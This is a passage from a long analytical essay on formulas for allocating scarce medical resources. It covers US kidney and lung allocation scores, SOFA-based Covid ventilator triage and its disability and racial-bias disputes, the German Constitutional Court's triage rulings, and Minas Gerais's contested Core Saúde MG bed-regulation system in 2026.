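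The formula predicts survival only moderately well. Given two patients, it correctly picks the one who will live longer about 69% of the time, and a model with every available variable reached only about 71%. The committee defended the formula by saying it would be used only to separate two broad groups, not to rank patients within them. That defence is reasonable for people at opposite ends of the scale but weaker for those near the cutoff, such as a 50-year-old without diabetes who has not yet started dialysis and ranks at 18%.

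Friedewald's presentation compares the annual gains from the main designs:

| Design | Gain in life-years | Kidneys going to people over 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching for the best fifth (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

By these figures, adopting the last design instead of LYFT lost 17,414 life-years a year, or two-thirds of the possible gain. Dropping the 2011 plan on legal grounds accounted for 6,843 of those life-years, although that plan would have lowered older patients' share by only six percentage points.

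These figures exaggerate the loss, because they include years that patients would have lived on dialysis. The 8,380 comes from multiplying the number of transplants by median survival afterwards, under the old rules and the new, and taking the difference. OPTN's 2012 proposal also reports the extra life per transplant compared with staying on the list. It rises only from 5.01 years, across 11,531 simulated transplants under the old rules, to 5.27 years, across 11,365 under the new ones. So the net gain was about 2,100 life-years, a quarter of the 8,380.

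The presentation gives no net figure for LYFT itself. If about a third of LYFT's gain was net, as in the 2008 blend, the compromise gave up about 6,400 life-years a year, or roughly seven months per transplant. Compared with the blend, it gave up about 1,300, or about 2,200 after scaling the older simulation up to the same number of transplants. These are rough estimates because the simulations used data from different years, but they suggest that the compromise gave up considerably fewer life-years than the published totals imply.

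A life-years formula has probably become more politically difficult since then, because most kidney candidates now belong to the age group that tends to score lower. *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years*, a study that recalculates LYFT with newer data, reports that people aged 55 or over were 33% of candidates in 1999 and 55% in 2021.

### The 2005 lung score and Sarah Murnaghan

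Lungs were different because there is no long-term equivalent of dialysis for them. From 2005, the network ranked patients aged 12 and over by a score based on two predictions. *W* was the number of days a patient would be expected to live over the next year without a transplant, and *P* the number over the first year after one. The raw score was

*P* − 2*W*

and the network then rescaled it to run from 0 to 100. The formula is the same as (*P* − *W*) − *W*, which is survival benefit minus survival without a transplant. It therefore counts urgency twice. If one patient would live 100 days without a transplant and 200 with one, and another 200 without and 300 with, both gain 100 days, but the first ranks higher. Anything that happened more than a year after the operation made no difference.

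In 2013 the rules for younger children became a national controversy. Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was dying in a Philadelphia hospital. The score did not cover children under 12, because too few of them had had lung transplants for statisticians to build a reliable model. These children had priority for lungs from young children, which are scarce, but could get lungs from an adult donor only after the adults and adolescents in the area. An adult who was much less ill could come before her.

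Her parents campaigned against the rule. Kathleen Sebelius, the federal health secretary, refused to make an exception, saying no individual should pick who lives and who dies. On 5 June a federal judge ordered Sebelius to suspend the rule for Murnaghan. Five days later the network's executive committee allowed doctors to request that a child under 12 be ranked like an adolescent. Murnaghan received adult lungs on 12 June. They failed, but a second transplant three days later saved her life.

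Her parents wanted the score applied to her, so they were not objecting to her being reduced to a number. They objected to a procedure that excluded her from the score because of her age. Defenders of the rule objected to a judge making the decision. A judge who sees one patient cannot know who else is waiting, and giving lungs to a child in the news takes them from someone else on the list. The network's response was better than the judge's because it let any child's doctors make the same request, whether or not the family had a lawyer or press coverage.

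### Points for everything

In 2023 the network replaced the lung score with what it calls continuous distribution. The old rules sorted patients into categories, such as distance from the donor's hospital, before comparing their scores. A patient just outside a boundary could lose to a much less urgent patient just inside it. The new system, as OPTN (2021) described it when proposing the change, removes these boundaries and combines all the factors in a single score. The points add up to 100:

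| Factor | Maximum points |
| --- | --- |
| Expected survival over one year without a transplant (less survival earns more points) | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years with a transplant | 25 |
| Blood type, height and immune sensitivity that make a match harder to find | 15 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |
| Ease of transporting the lungs | 10 |

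Under two of these changes, urgency and survival after the transplant now have equal weight, and survival is counted over five years instead of one. A child in Murnaghan's position would also get 20 points for age alone, nearly as many as the most urgent patient gets for urgency. Those 20 points come from a judgement that children should come first, not from a prediction, and anyone can see how much weight that judgement carries.

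To help set the weights, the network used the analytic hierarchy process, in which participants compare two factors at a time and say which matters more, and by how much. Suppose someone thinks urgency is twice as important as later survival and four times as important as easy transport, and that later survival is twice as important as easy transport. The weights are then in the ratio 4:2:1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%. People's answers are seldom so consistent, so the method finds the weights that fit them best.

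James Alcorn, who presented the work at a symposium on the method, says that hundreds of members of the transplant community took part, so the participants were not a sample of the general public. The lung committee did the exercise too. According to the minutes of its October 2020 meeting (OPTN, 2020), members discussed "exchange rates" between factors before doing the exercise a second time. The minutes describe the results only as something that "can help inform" the weights.

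Statisticians derived other weights by taking lists of patients ranked under the old rules and calculating which weights would best reproduce the order. Valapour and colleagues report that several rounds of this analysis led the network to give 15% of the score to candidates' biology and 20% to patient access, and that the committee wanted further analysis. The method helps avoid sudden changes, but it reproduces the values in the existing policy, whether or not anyone still agrees with them. By 2021 the committee's chair was presenting the equal weights of 25 for urgency and later survival (Lease 2021, *Changes in Lung Allocation*).

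Alcorn reported that initial modelling predicted deaths on the waiting list would fall by over a third. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the first national and multicentre studies, finds that transplant rates have risen and waiting-list mortality has fallen. As with the British liver score, the rules on geography changed at the same time, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement.

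The network intends to use the same framework for all solid organs, according to a lecture published by the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2024). Kidneys have taken longer: the kidney committee held its own values exercise in 2022 but had not completed a replacement for the 2014 system by mid-2025. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a 2024 review of American organ scores, describes the 2014 system as current. Hospitals would still make many of the decisions under a new score. In October 2026, ABC News quoted the kidney specialist Syed Ali Husain on a large study that found a roughly 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients get a transplant, partly because some surgeons accept kidneys that others refuse.

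### Whether consultation changed the choices

Public input clearly changed the kidney policy. The committee began with a formula that would have given 29% of kidneys to people over 50 and ended with one that gave them 52%, and it made the largest concessions after public forums. But lawyers were responsible for the end of age matching, so the public caused only part of the change.

The lung exercise is harder to judge. The committee had the community's answers, its own answers, the weights implied by the old policy and simulations of the results, and could combine them as it liked. Isolating the effect of the consultation would require knowing what weights the committee would have chosen without it. It would also require asking patients whether they found the new score more acceptable, and why, because fewer deaths could make a system more popular even if nobody had been consulted.

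A computer experiment on kidney exchange offers a cleaner comparison. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm usually looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, but several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgements to break the ties.

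They first asked people online which characteristics should affect priority. From the answers they built eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A second group chose between these patients two at a time. The researchers then gave each type of patient a weight, using a model in which the chance that people prefer patient *i* to patient *j* is

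*wᵢ* / (*wᵢ* + *wⱼ*)

If one patient has a weight of 1 and another 0.25, people are expected to choose the first 80% of the time. Participants favoured the young, light drinkers and the healthy. In simulated exchanges, the new algorithm arranged as many transplants as before but gave more of them to the types of patients people preferred. The change most affected patients whose blood types already made a match hard to find.

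Public values here changed who received a kidney without reducing the number of transplants, because the researchers let the weights decide only between equally large sets of swaps. This would not have been possible with LYFT, where every step towards older patients' wishes reduced the life-years gained. The experiment used only three characteristics, with two extreme values each, and an online sample that may not represent the public. People's answers to such questions can also be unstable, and averaging them hides disagreement, which a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), addressed using the same team's data.

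A more basic difficulty is that there may be public preferences a transplant service should not act on. Many of the participants would have put heavy drinkers lower on the list, which looks more like a judgement of what people deserve than of how much they would benefit. They also preferred a 30-year-old to a 70-year-old, while people at the 2009 forum opposed a formula that favoured the young. The forum included representatives of kidney patients, many of whom stood to lose their place, whereas the online participants had nothing at stake. A service that wants to build public values into a score has to decide which of these groups it means by the public.

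## Survival scores for ventilators in the Covid-19 pandemic

The committees behind the liver, kidney and lung scores had years for simulations and public comment, but in March 2020 hospitals feared that within weeks they would run out of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients who cannot. Some American states and hospital systems already had emergency plans, known as crisis standards of care, for such a shortage, and others wrote them in a hurry. Most of the plans ranked patients by a score that doctors had devised for another purpose. Many American hospitals came close to needing a plan, but Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in 2021 that none had yet had to use one. The dispute was therefore about what the plans would have done.

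### The case for saving the most lives

The best-known defence of ranking patients by survival is *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, which Emanuel, Persad and colleagues published on 23 March 2020. They estimated that if only 5% of Americans caught the virus, about 960,000 people would need intensive care over the epidemic. The country had between 68,000 and 85,000 adult intensive-care beds. A shortage would force somebody to choose between patients, so they thought the only open question was how to do it ethically and consistently, rather than by a doctor's intuition "in the heat of the moment".

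Their main rule is to save as many people as possible. Suppose a hospital has 100 ventilators and 200 patients who will die without one. Half have a 60% chance of surviving on a ventilator, and the other half have a 30% chance. Treating the first group saves about 60 people, treating the second saves about 30, and drawing lots among all 200 saves about 45. Anyone who prefers the lottery to treating the first group has to accept about 15 more deaths to give everyone the same chance of getting a ventilator. Emanuel and colleagues point out that this can be hard to accept even for people who aren't utilitarians, because anyone who thinks each human life has paramount value also has a reason to want more people to live. They add that governments were asking health workers to take risks and the public to make sacrifices, which is hard to justify if the promise of saving lives is illusory.

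Giving ventilators to Covid patients in order of arrival would favour people who live near a hospital, though the rule may look neutral. It would also exclude those who fell ill later, perhaps because they had followed public health advice. The American kidney system relies heavily on waiting time, but kidney patients can survive for years on dialysis. Emanuel and colleagues would use a lottery only between patients with similar chances, where they prefer it to fine distinctions that a doctor in a hurry can't make reliably.

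They are more cautious about life-years. They would compare how long patients are likely to live afterwards only when the patients have similar chances of surviving the illness. They leave out quality of life because collecting the information takes too long and using it raises ethical and legal problems.

By the same reasoning, they think a hospital may move a ventilator from a patient who is doing badly to a new arrival with a much better chance of survival, provided it warned patients of this at admission. They admit that doing so would traumatise staff and that some would refuse. Many doctors find this conclusion much harder to accept.

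They also wanted the people affected to help set the rules, and a separate triage officer or committee to help apply them, so that no doctor had to choose alone at the bedside. Patients could appeal only against procedural mistakes.

The bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes objected that the four values behind these recommendations are inconsistent. Her *Pandemic Justice* lists them as maximising benefits, equality, rewarding people who help others, and priority for the worst off. Emanuel and colleagues avoid open contradiction by ranking the values. For instance, they would treat the sickest first only when this also maximises benefit. The ranking makes the scheme workable, but the other values then do little except break ties and move health workers up the queue.

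### From organ failure to a place in the queue

To save the most lives, a hospital has to know who is likely to survive. Most plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, cite a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies used it. A European working group developed SOFA in 1994 to describe how sick sepsis patients were, and wrote that they had designed it "not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications". SOFA uses the worst readings of the past 24 hours to score each of six organ systems from 0, for working normally, to 4, for failing, and adds up the scores.

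Here is how an imaginary 60-year-old woman with Covid pneumonia might score:

| Organ system | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Lungs | 3 |
| Kidneys | 3 |
| Circulation | 1 |
| Blood clotting | 1 |
| Liver | 0 |
| Nervous system | 0 |
| Total | 8 |

New York's guidelines sorted patients into three tiers, with lower scores getting higher priority: 7 points or fewer, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. Many other states used similar tiers. This patient is in the middle tier, so she gets a ventilator only if any are left after everyone in the top tier has one. But SOFA would give her the same three points for her kidneys even if they had worked poorly for years and the infection had not made them worse. It measures kidney function mainly by creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and does not distinguish a chronic problem from a new one. Without those points she would score 5 and be in the top tier.

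Some plans also counted expected life span. The model policy that the University of Pittsburgh (2020) published that spring had two goals, saving lives and saving life-years. It scored patients from 1 to 8, with fewer points meaning higher priority. Patients got one to four points for organ failure. They got two more if they had a condition that made them more than 50% likely to die within five years, or four more if it made them more than 50% likely to die within one year.

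Suppose our patient gets two points for organ failure and two for a heart condition, making four. A man with worse organ failure but no long-term illness gets three, so he goes first, even though by the plan's own measure she is more likely to leave hospital alive. Emanuel and colleagues would have used life span only to choose between patients with similar chances of survival, but adding the points lets it outweigh a real difference in those chances. The model also didn't specify exactly which illnesses counted, so much depended on what a doctor assumed about a patient's future.

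By June 2021 the University of Pittsburgh (2021) had replaced the second goal, saving life-years, with promoting equitable access.

### The disability and age complaints

The American complaints began with an older and cruder plan, a 2010 Alabama document that allegedly allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia". It also appeared to treat age as a possible reason to exclude patients. Alabama had issued new guidelines in February 2020, but the old document was still on some state websites, and it was unclear whether it still applied. Two disability organisations, the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc, complained to the Office for Civil Rights at the federal health department (HHS).

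Partly in response, the office issued guidance on 28 March telling hospitals not to put disabled or older people at the back of the line, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*. It closed the Alabama case on 8 April without a finding that the state had broken the law. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), the state agreed to take down the old criteria, to say publicly that they were not in effect, and not to include age cutoffs or rules singling out particular disabilities in future plans.

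The people who wrote the criteria may have excluded patients with a profound intellectual disability because they believed such patients rarely survive on a ventilator, a prediction that a doctor could check for each patient. Or they may have believed that these lives were less worth saving, in which case data about survival would not resolve the complaint. The federal office objected on both grounds. It criticised the lack of individual assessment, and its director, Roger Severino, also said that hospitals should not give disabled people lower priority because of a supposedly lower quality of life.

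A dispute in Britain concerned a frailty scale. On 20 March 2020 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, told hospitals to assess all adults for frailty when deciding about intensive care. The scale it recommended depends largely on how much help a person needs with everyday tasks. A healthy 30-year-old with cerebral palsy who needs help to wash and dress could therefore be rated as frail as an 85-year-old in failing health. Disability groups protested, and within a week NICE amended the guideline to tell doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism.

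In the United States, the complaints affected the use of age more widely than the Alabama settlement required. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes how many states reduced the role of age in their plans, or removed it completely, after the federal guidance. No court ruled on whether the law required this.

### How well the score predicted

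In 2021, Raschke and colleagues published the first large test of SOFA on Covid patients who needed ventilators. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they studied 675 patients in 18 American intensive-care units and used the worst readings from the 48 hours before each patient went on a ventilator. Healio's *SOFA score inadequate for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reports that the score had an AUC of 0.59, not much better than the 0.5 from guessing, while age alone had an AUC of 0.66.

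Sherak and colleagues then studied everyone admitted with Covid to the five hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System over four months of 2020, and a large group of intensive-care patients from before the pandemic. The table combines the two studies.

| Patients | AUC of SOFA | AUC of age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 675 with Covid, on ventilators | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2,648 with Covid, in hospital | 0.68 | 0.80 |
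| 642 of those 2,648, in intensive care | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 75,601 in intensive care, 2014–15 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

SOFA predicted survival reasonably well for patients before 2020, but poorly for patients with Covid-19, the new disease that would have put the plans into use. In many guidelines, a score of 6 or more meant that a patient was unlikely to survive, but only 33% of the Yale New Haven patients with such scores died. The death rate exceeded 50% only among those with scores of 12 or more.

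One smaller study found the opposite. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.88 for 320 Covid patients in severe respiratory distress at Henry Ford Hospital. Only 111 of them needed a ventilator, so their illness probably varied more in severity, which makes deaths easier to predict. A triage officer must choose among patients who all need a ventilator, which is harder.

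Better scores exist, but they are harder to use in an emergency. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)*, a paper that proposes a score for Covid, discusses APACHE IVa, a general score that predicts deaths in intensive care more accurately than competing scores. APACHE IVa requires 145 variables, and it uses readings from admission instead of from the moment a patient needs a ventilator.

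Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, found that the score also predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients. When they simulated triage under a crisis plan, the score wrongly denied 9.4% of all Black patients the highest priority. Leaving out creatinine reduced the error. That fits Hermsen and colleagues' explanation that chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans and SOFA counts it as if it were acute. The imaginary patient who lost her place because of three kidney points shows how this would happen.

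Miller, Han and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate group of critically ill patients (*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, 2021). At equal scores, Black patients died less often than white patients, which put them at a disadvantage throughout the range of scores.

Sherak and colleagues found no significant racial difference in death rates among Covid patients with the same score, but their study included only 673 Black patients and could have missed a moderate difference. Some later plans tried to correct for the problem. The *Crisis Care Triage Algorithm* (2022) tells staff to adjust the score for chronic kidney disease, make allowances for disabilities, and pause to check for bias before confirming a patient's priority.

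Taking age out of the plans made their predictions worse. Hermsen and colleagues studied 7,660 patients on life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals. At the ten hospitals where they tested their models, New York's three tiers had an AUC of 0.51, which is close to useless. SOFA predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. It predicted 14% for patients over 80, and 31% died. They proposed adding age to the score:

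SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

Each decade of age then counts as much as 2.6 points of organ failure. Under the new formula, a 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 9 gets about 12 and a 75-year-old with a SOFA score of 5 gets about 20, so the younger patient would go first. New York's tiers would put the older patient first. The new formula predicts only who will survive intensive care, not how many years they have left, but older patients still get much lower priority under it than under SOFA alone.

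So removing life-years from a plan's aim does not make age irrelevant. Hermsen and colleagues, who include Govind Persad, a co-author of the 2020 defence, argue that ignoring age costs lives and is unfair to younger patients. They also think the law does not require ignoring it, because of the exception that let the kidney committee use age as a stand-in for something it could not measure. Their case is strong if the aim is to save the most lives. An older patient could accept their figures and still object to a policy that assigns nearly 15 points for being 75 but four for complete failure of an organ.

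### The German rulings

Germany had no law on triage, so most doctors relied on recommendations from DIVI, the association for intensive-care and emergency medicine. These made a patient's chance of surviving the acute illness the decisive criterion. Nine people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this left disabled patients without protection. The court refused them an emergency order in July 2020 because hospitals were not at specific risk of running out of intensive-care capacity at the time, but it ruled in favour of eight of them on 16 December 2021.

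The Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) lets doctors consider the chance of surviving the present illness when they rank patients. The judges reasoned that this does not involve judging what a life is worth. They rejected long-term survival as a criterion for two reasons. The first concerns the aim, which would become maximising life spans instead of survival, so patients whose disability really does shorten their lives would regularly lose out. The second concerns prediction, because doctors who wrongly assume that disabled people die young would make the disadvantage worse.

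The judges treated frailty in a similar way. They did not object to scales in general, which can make decisions faster and more consistent. But DIVI referred to a frailty scale that was designed for other purposes and does not account for disability. Doctors might therefore rate disabled people as frail because they need help in daily life, or assume that their quality of life is poor.

The court held that the constitution's ban on disadvantaging people because of disability obliged the legislature to act on the risk that hospitals would discriminate against disabled patients. It did not find that any hospital had done so. It left the method to the legislature, but suggested criteria fixed by law, a second doctor's agreement, or better training.

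The federal parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises the rules, which applied only to shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two experienced doctors generally had to examine the patient independently and agree. Once a patient had a bed or ventilator, nobody could take it away to give to someone else.

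These rules made it harder to save the most lives. The American figures suggest that doctors judge short-term survival less accurately when they have to ignore age. The ban on reallocation also made access to a ventilator depend partly on the luck of arriving first. If a patient with a 10% chance of survival took the last ventilator in the morning, a patient with an 80% chance who arrived that afternoon could not have it, whereas Emanuel and colleagues would have allowed the transfer. But patients already on ventilators did not have to fear losing them to someone with a better prognosis.

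Doctors brought the next challenge. According to the Bremen medical chamber's statement, *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), those who sued included two emergency and intensive-care doctors from Bremerhaven. They objected to parliament telling doctors how to make a decision that they regarded as medical.

They won, but on a narrower ground. In an order dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November, the Constitutional Court struck down the whole of section 5c. The operative text, in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares the section void and incompatible with Article 12(1) of the constitution, which protects the freedom to practise an occupation. According to the Library of Congress, the court held that this freedom includes a doctor's choice of treatment, so only a law valid in every respect can restrict it. Section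 5c was invalid because the constitution gives the power to regulate triage to the 16 states, not the federation. Two of the eight judges dissented.

The court did not decide whether short-term survival is the right criterion or whether a law may forbid doctors to reallocate a ventilator, and it did not say that doctors must be free to choose without any law. It rejected the claim that section 5c violated the doctors' freedom of conscience, because they had described their work only in general terms, without pointing to particular treatment decisions. A state could pass much the same rules, and the duty to protect disabled patients that the court announced in 2021 still stands.

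The Bremen chamber welcomed the decision. The German Disability Council called it a disastrous signal in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) and warned that a disabled person's protection might now depend on where they live. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree on uniform rules. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025), complained that the court had told "the legislature" to act, then ruled four years later that parliament was not the legislature responsible. In any state that passes no law of its own, doctors would again have to rely on professional recommendations, which the court found in 2021 to be inadequate protection.

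## The hospital bed system in Minas Gerais, Brazil, in 2026

Since 19 May 2026, the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais has used a computed priority score to help decide who gets a public hospital bed. Less than a month later, a family publicly blamed the score for a death. About a week after that, the state announced that deaths had fallen by 36%. Neither the death nor the percentage shows whether the system saves lives.

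### How the system ranks patients

When a public hospital in Minas Gerais cannot give a patient the care they need, its staff ask a regulation centre to find a bed elsewhere. From 2006 they did this through software called SUSFácil, which handled more than 1.1 million patients in 2024. Regulating doctors in 13 regional centres read the information hospitals sent and chose where each patient should go.

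The replacement is Core Saúde MG, which the newspaper Folha da Manhã describes as centralising this work in Belo Horizonte, the state capital. Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*, an announcement from the state's news agency, sets out how a request proceeds:

1. The hospital treating the patient fills in compulsory fields about the patient's condition and can attach test results.
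2. The software computes indicators of priority from these data and makes a first classification of the case.
3. A regulating doctor reassesses the request, taking account of severity, the type of care needed and which suitable beds are free.
4. A doctor at the receiving hospital looks at the case and accepts the patient.

The stated aim, to put the most severe cases first, is close to Larrey's. But when the department launched Core, it did not explain how the software weighs a patient's data or whether AI produces the priority indicators. They could come from a trained model or from a fixed table of points like SOFA. Newspapers call Core an AI system, and in October 2025 the state's health secretary, Fábio Baccheretti, promised AI in the planned platform. However, in Agência Minas' *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*, he described the AI's job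 as filtering and cross-checking data so that staff could find the right bed faster.

SUSFácil had automatic rules too. The health department's manual for the old system, *Tutorial SUSfacilMG Centrais de Regulacao* (SES-MG, 2023), tells hospitals to update each patient's condition every 12 hours. If a hospital entered no update for 72 hours, or left a question from the centre unanswered for that long, the software cancelled the request. A regulating doctor, Maria Ângela Monteiro, told Agência Minas that the centres depended directly on the work of the medical team at the bedside. So even before Core, the doctor who chose a patient's destination had usually never seen the patient and relied on what someone else had typed.

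### The death of Rebeca Molina

Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, went into hospital in the town of São João Nepomuceno on 2 June with what seemed to be gallstones. Her condition quickly worsened and she needed intensive care. Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed*, which draws on interviews by the Brazilian news outlet MG1, reports that her family went to court to try to speed up her transfer to an ICU. According to RT en Español's *Muerte de mujer en espera de UCI desata críticas* (2026), a summary of a report by the Brazilian news site g1, a bed came free on 6 June in Oliveira, about 300 km away. Molina flew there in a private plane and died within hours. Her family puts the wait at five days. The recorded cause of death is septic shock, though the family says doctors are still investigating whether something else, such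 as botulism, contributed.

Her twin sister, Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, a lawyer, told MG1 that Molina should have scored 10 but that the system would accept only 6.8. She also said that "doctors lost the autonomy to decide if a patient is very seriously ill", and that her sister was more than a number. The complaint about the score is an objection to the prediction, and the complaint about doctors' autonomy is an objection to who decides.

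The longer quotations in IBTimes UK leave some doubt about what went wrong with the score. Furtado said patients at 8 or even 6.9 could go ahead of her sister, and that the system would not accept a higher severity because of the test results it kept receiving. She may have meant that the results were getting worse and the score failed to reflect this, which would be a fault in the software. Or she may have meant that the results did not justify a higher score, although the doctors at the bedside could see that Molina was dying. That would be another case of Meehl's broken leg, where an important fact is missing from the data.

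The health department denied that Core had harmed Molina. It told MG1 that she had entered the system immediately, that Core had not fundamentally changed the criteria for care or how staff look for beds, and that the choice of bed depends on clinical needs as well as distance. The New York Telegraph's *Woman dies after AI hospital delay* also reports the department saying that doctors still oversee the process.

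This is compatible with much of what Furtado said. A regulating doctor in Belo Horizonte may have been able to overrule the score while the doctors treating Molina could not. The treating doctors would not have had the final say under SUSFácil either. The department could publish how often regulating doctors change the first classification, and what happens to those patients, to show whether Core made the treating doctors' judgement count for less. Meehl proposed the same record of overrides in the 1950s.

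Even if the score of 6.8 was wrong, it caused Molina's death only if a higher score would have got her a suitable bed sooner and she would then have survived. If no such bed was free, a patient with a score of 10 would have waited as well. The records could show which beds opened between 2 and 6 June and who received them. Doctors would have to judge whether earlier intensive care would have saved her, which is harder while her underlying illness is uncertain.

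Even proof that the score caused her death would not show that Core increases deaths overall. Suppose that 60 patients a month die waiting under an old system and 40 under a new one. The new ranking might have saved 30 people who would have died before, and killed 10 who would have lived. The families of those 10 would be right to blame it, and newspapers could interview them. Newspapers could not do the same with the 30 survivors, who would have no way of knowing that the new ranking had saved them.

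However, a single case can expose a fault. An investigator could check from Molina's record alone whether her score stayed at 6.8 while her test results got worse. If it did, the same thing could happen to any patient who deteriorates quickly.

People also died in the queue before Core existed. *Mulher morre esperando leito em UPA de JF e TJMG determina indenização* (2026) reports on a woman with acute leukaemia who went to an urgent-care unit in the city of Juiz de Fora in October 2022. She died there waiting for a specialist bed, despite a court order for her transfer. In 2026 the state's appeal court upheld a ruling that the state and the city must pay her four children R$140,000, though the decision was still open to appeal.

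### The 36% fall in deaths

On 19 June the state announced its results for Core's first month. The system had handled the admission of more than 120,000 people. Requests had risen from about 2,500 a day to about 4,500, and yet the average wait had fallen. Deaths were down 36% on the same period of 2025, when SUSFácil was in use. An earlier announcement, Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos*, gives more exact figures for the first days:

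| Daily average | SUSFácil | Core, first days | Core, first month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 2,562 | 3,013 | about 4,500 |
| Admissions | 1,929 | 2,047 | – |

A total of 120,000 people handled in a month is about 3,900 a day, nearly twice the rate of admissions in the first days. Either admissions almost doubled within weeks, or the total includes people who had asked for a bed but not yet received one. The figures for the first days also include patients the state transferred from the old system.

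The state published the percentage fall in deaths but not the number of deaths. A 36% fall could easily be chance if deaths went from 25 to 16, but not if they went from 2,500 to 1,600. The state also did not say whose deaths it counted. If it counted only patients who died before reaching a bed, the figure excludes Molina, who died after her transfer.

That choice could produce the whole result. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 100 die whatever the system does. Under the old software, 50 of them die in the queue and 50 after they reach a hospital bed. The new software moves patients into beds faster, so 32 die in the queue and 68 in a bed. Deaths in the queue have fallen by 36%, but total deaths are still 100.

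The growth in requests may make the claim look stronger than it is. If there were also about 2,500 requests a day in the same month of 2025, deaths per request fell by about 64%. A change in which patients the state counted, or how it counted them, seems a more likely explanation than new software cutting the risk of death by nearly two-thirds in a month. Hospitals may have begun to enter milder cases, for example, which would lower the rate without saving anyone. Recorded deaths would also fall if some of the sickest patients reached hospital without going through Core.

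Other things changed between the two years. The health department says the number of intensive-care beds in the state has grown by 30% in recent years. Soares (2026) reported in *MG* in July that five new regional hospitals were partly open or still under construction. A milder season for flu and other respiratory infections would also reduce deaths. Isolating the effect of Core would require adjusting for all of this and for how ill the patients were in each year.

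A gradual launch would have been a simpler way to find out how much Core contributed to the fall in deaths. The State Health Council, a public body that helps set health policy and oversees how the state carries it out, had wanted the department to introduce Core gradually, beginning in regions with less demand. If deaths had then fallen by 36% in the regions with Core and by 30% in those still using SUSFácil, most of the fall would have had some other cause. The department did not follow the proposal, so there was no region without Core to use as a comparison.

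### The lawsuit and the July hearing

Juiz de Fora sued the state on 9 June, arguing that the change had overloaded its hospitals, which provide specialist care for the surrounding region. *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026) reports the city's complaints that the state had not transferred the old system's data properly, which made queues hard to manage, and that it was sending patients to distant cities where their families could not easily visit. The city's health secretary said that more than 700 people from other towns had arrived within days by a "parallel" route, outside the normal process. If so, some patients were missing from the usual records.

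The city asked the court to make the state restore the normal flow of patients and investigate the harm. These requests concern how the state introduced the system and would leave a computed score in place. The state's lawyers declined to comment on the pending case. Zanella (2026), in *PJF move ação civil pública contra nova central estadual de regulação*, links the lawsuit to another death, that of a mother of twins seeking a neurological intensive-care bed.

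The complaint about distance is partly about what the system should aim for. A search across the whole state can find a bed sooner than a search of one region, but the bed may be far from home. The state says that Core favours nearby care whenever a suitable bed exists, but this does not settle how much longer a patient should wait for a closer bed.

On 1 July the human rights committee of the state legislature held a hearing. According to *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026), Bella Gonçalves, the legislator who requested the hearing, said the department had produced no tests showing that the system was safe. Airton Carlos da Silva, a regulating doctor who used to coordinate SUSFácil in the Belo Horizonte area, said that doctors like him had no part in developing Core and received too little training. He also said Core had sent patients to hospitals that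 were not equipped to treat them. A health workers' union wanted the state's audit court to examine the cost, about R$23 million.

The state prosecutor Josely Ramos Pontes had heard that staff struggled to register people without identity documents, and that Core held inconsistent information about which hospitals could perform which procedures. Prosecutors also complained that they could not see some of the indicators, including how many patients had died while waiting for a bed. This meant that an independent body with a duty to protect patients could not check the state's most important claim for the system, a 36% fall in deaths announced twelve days earlier.

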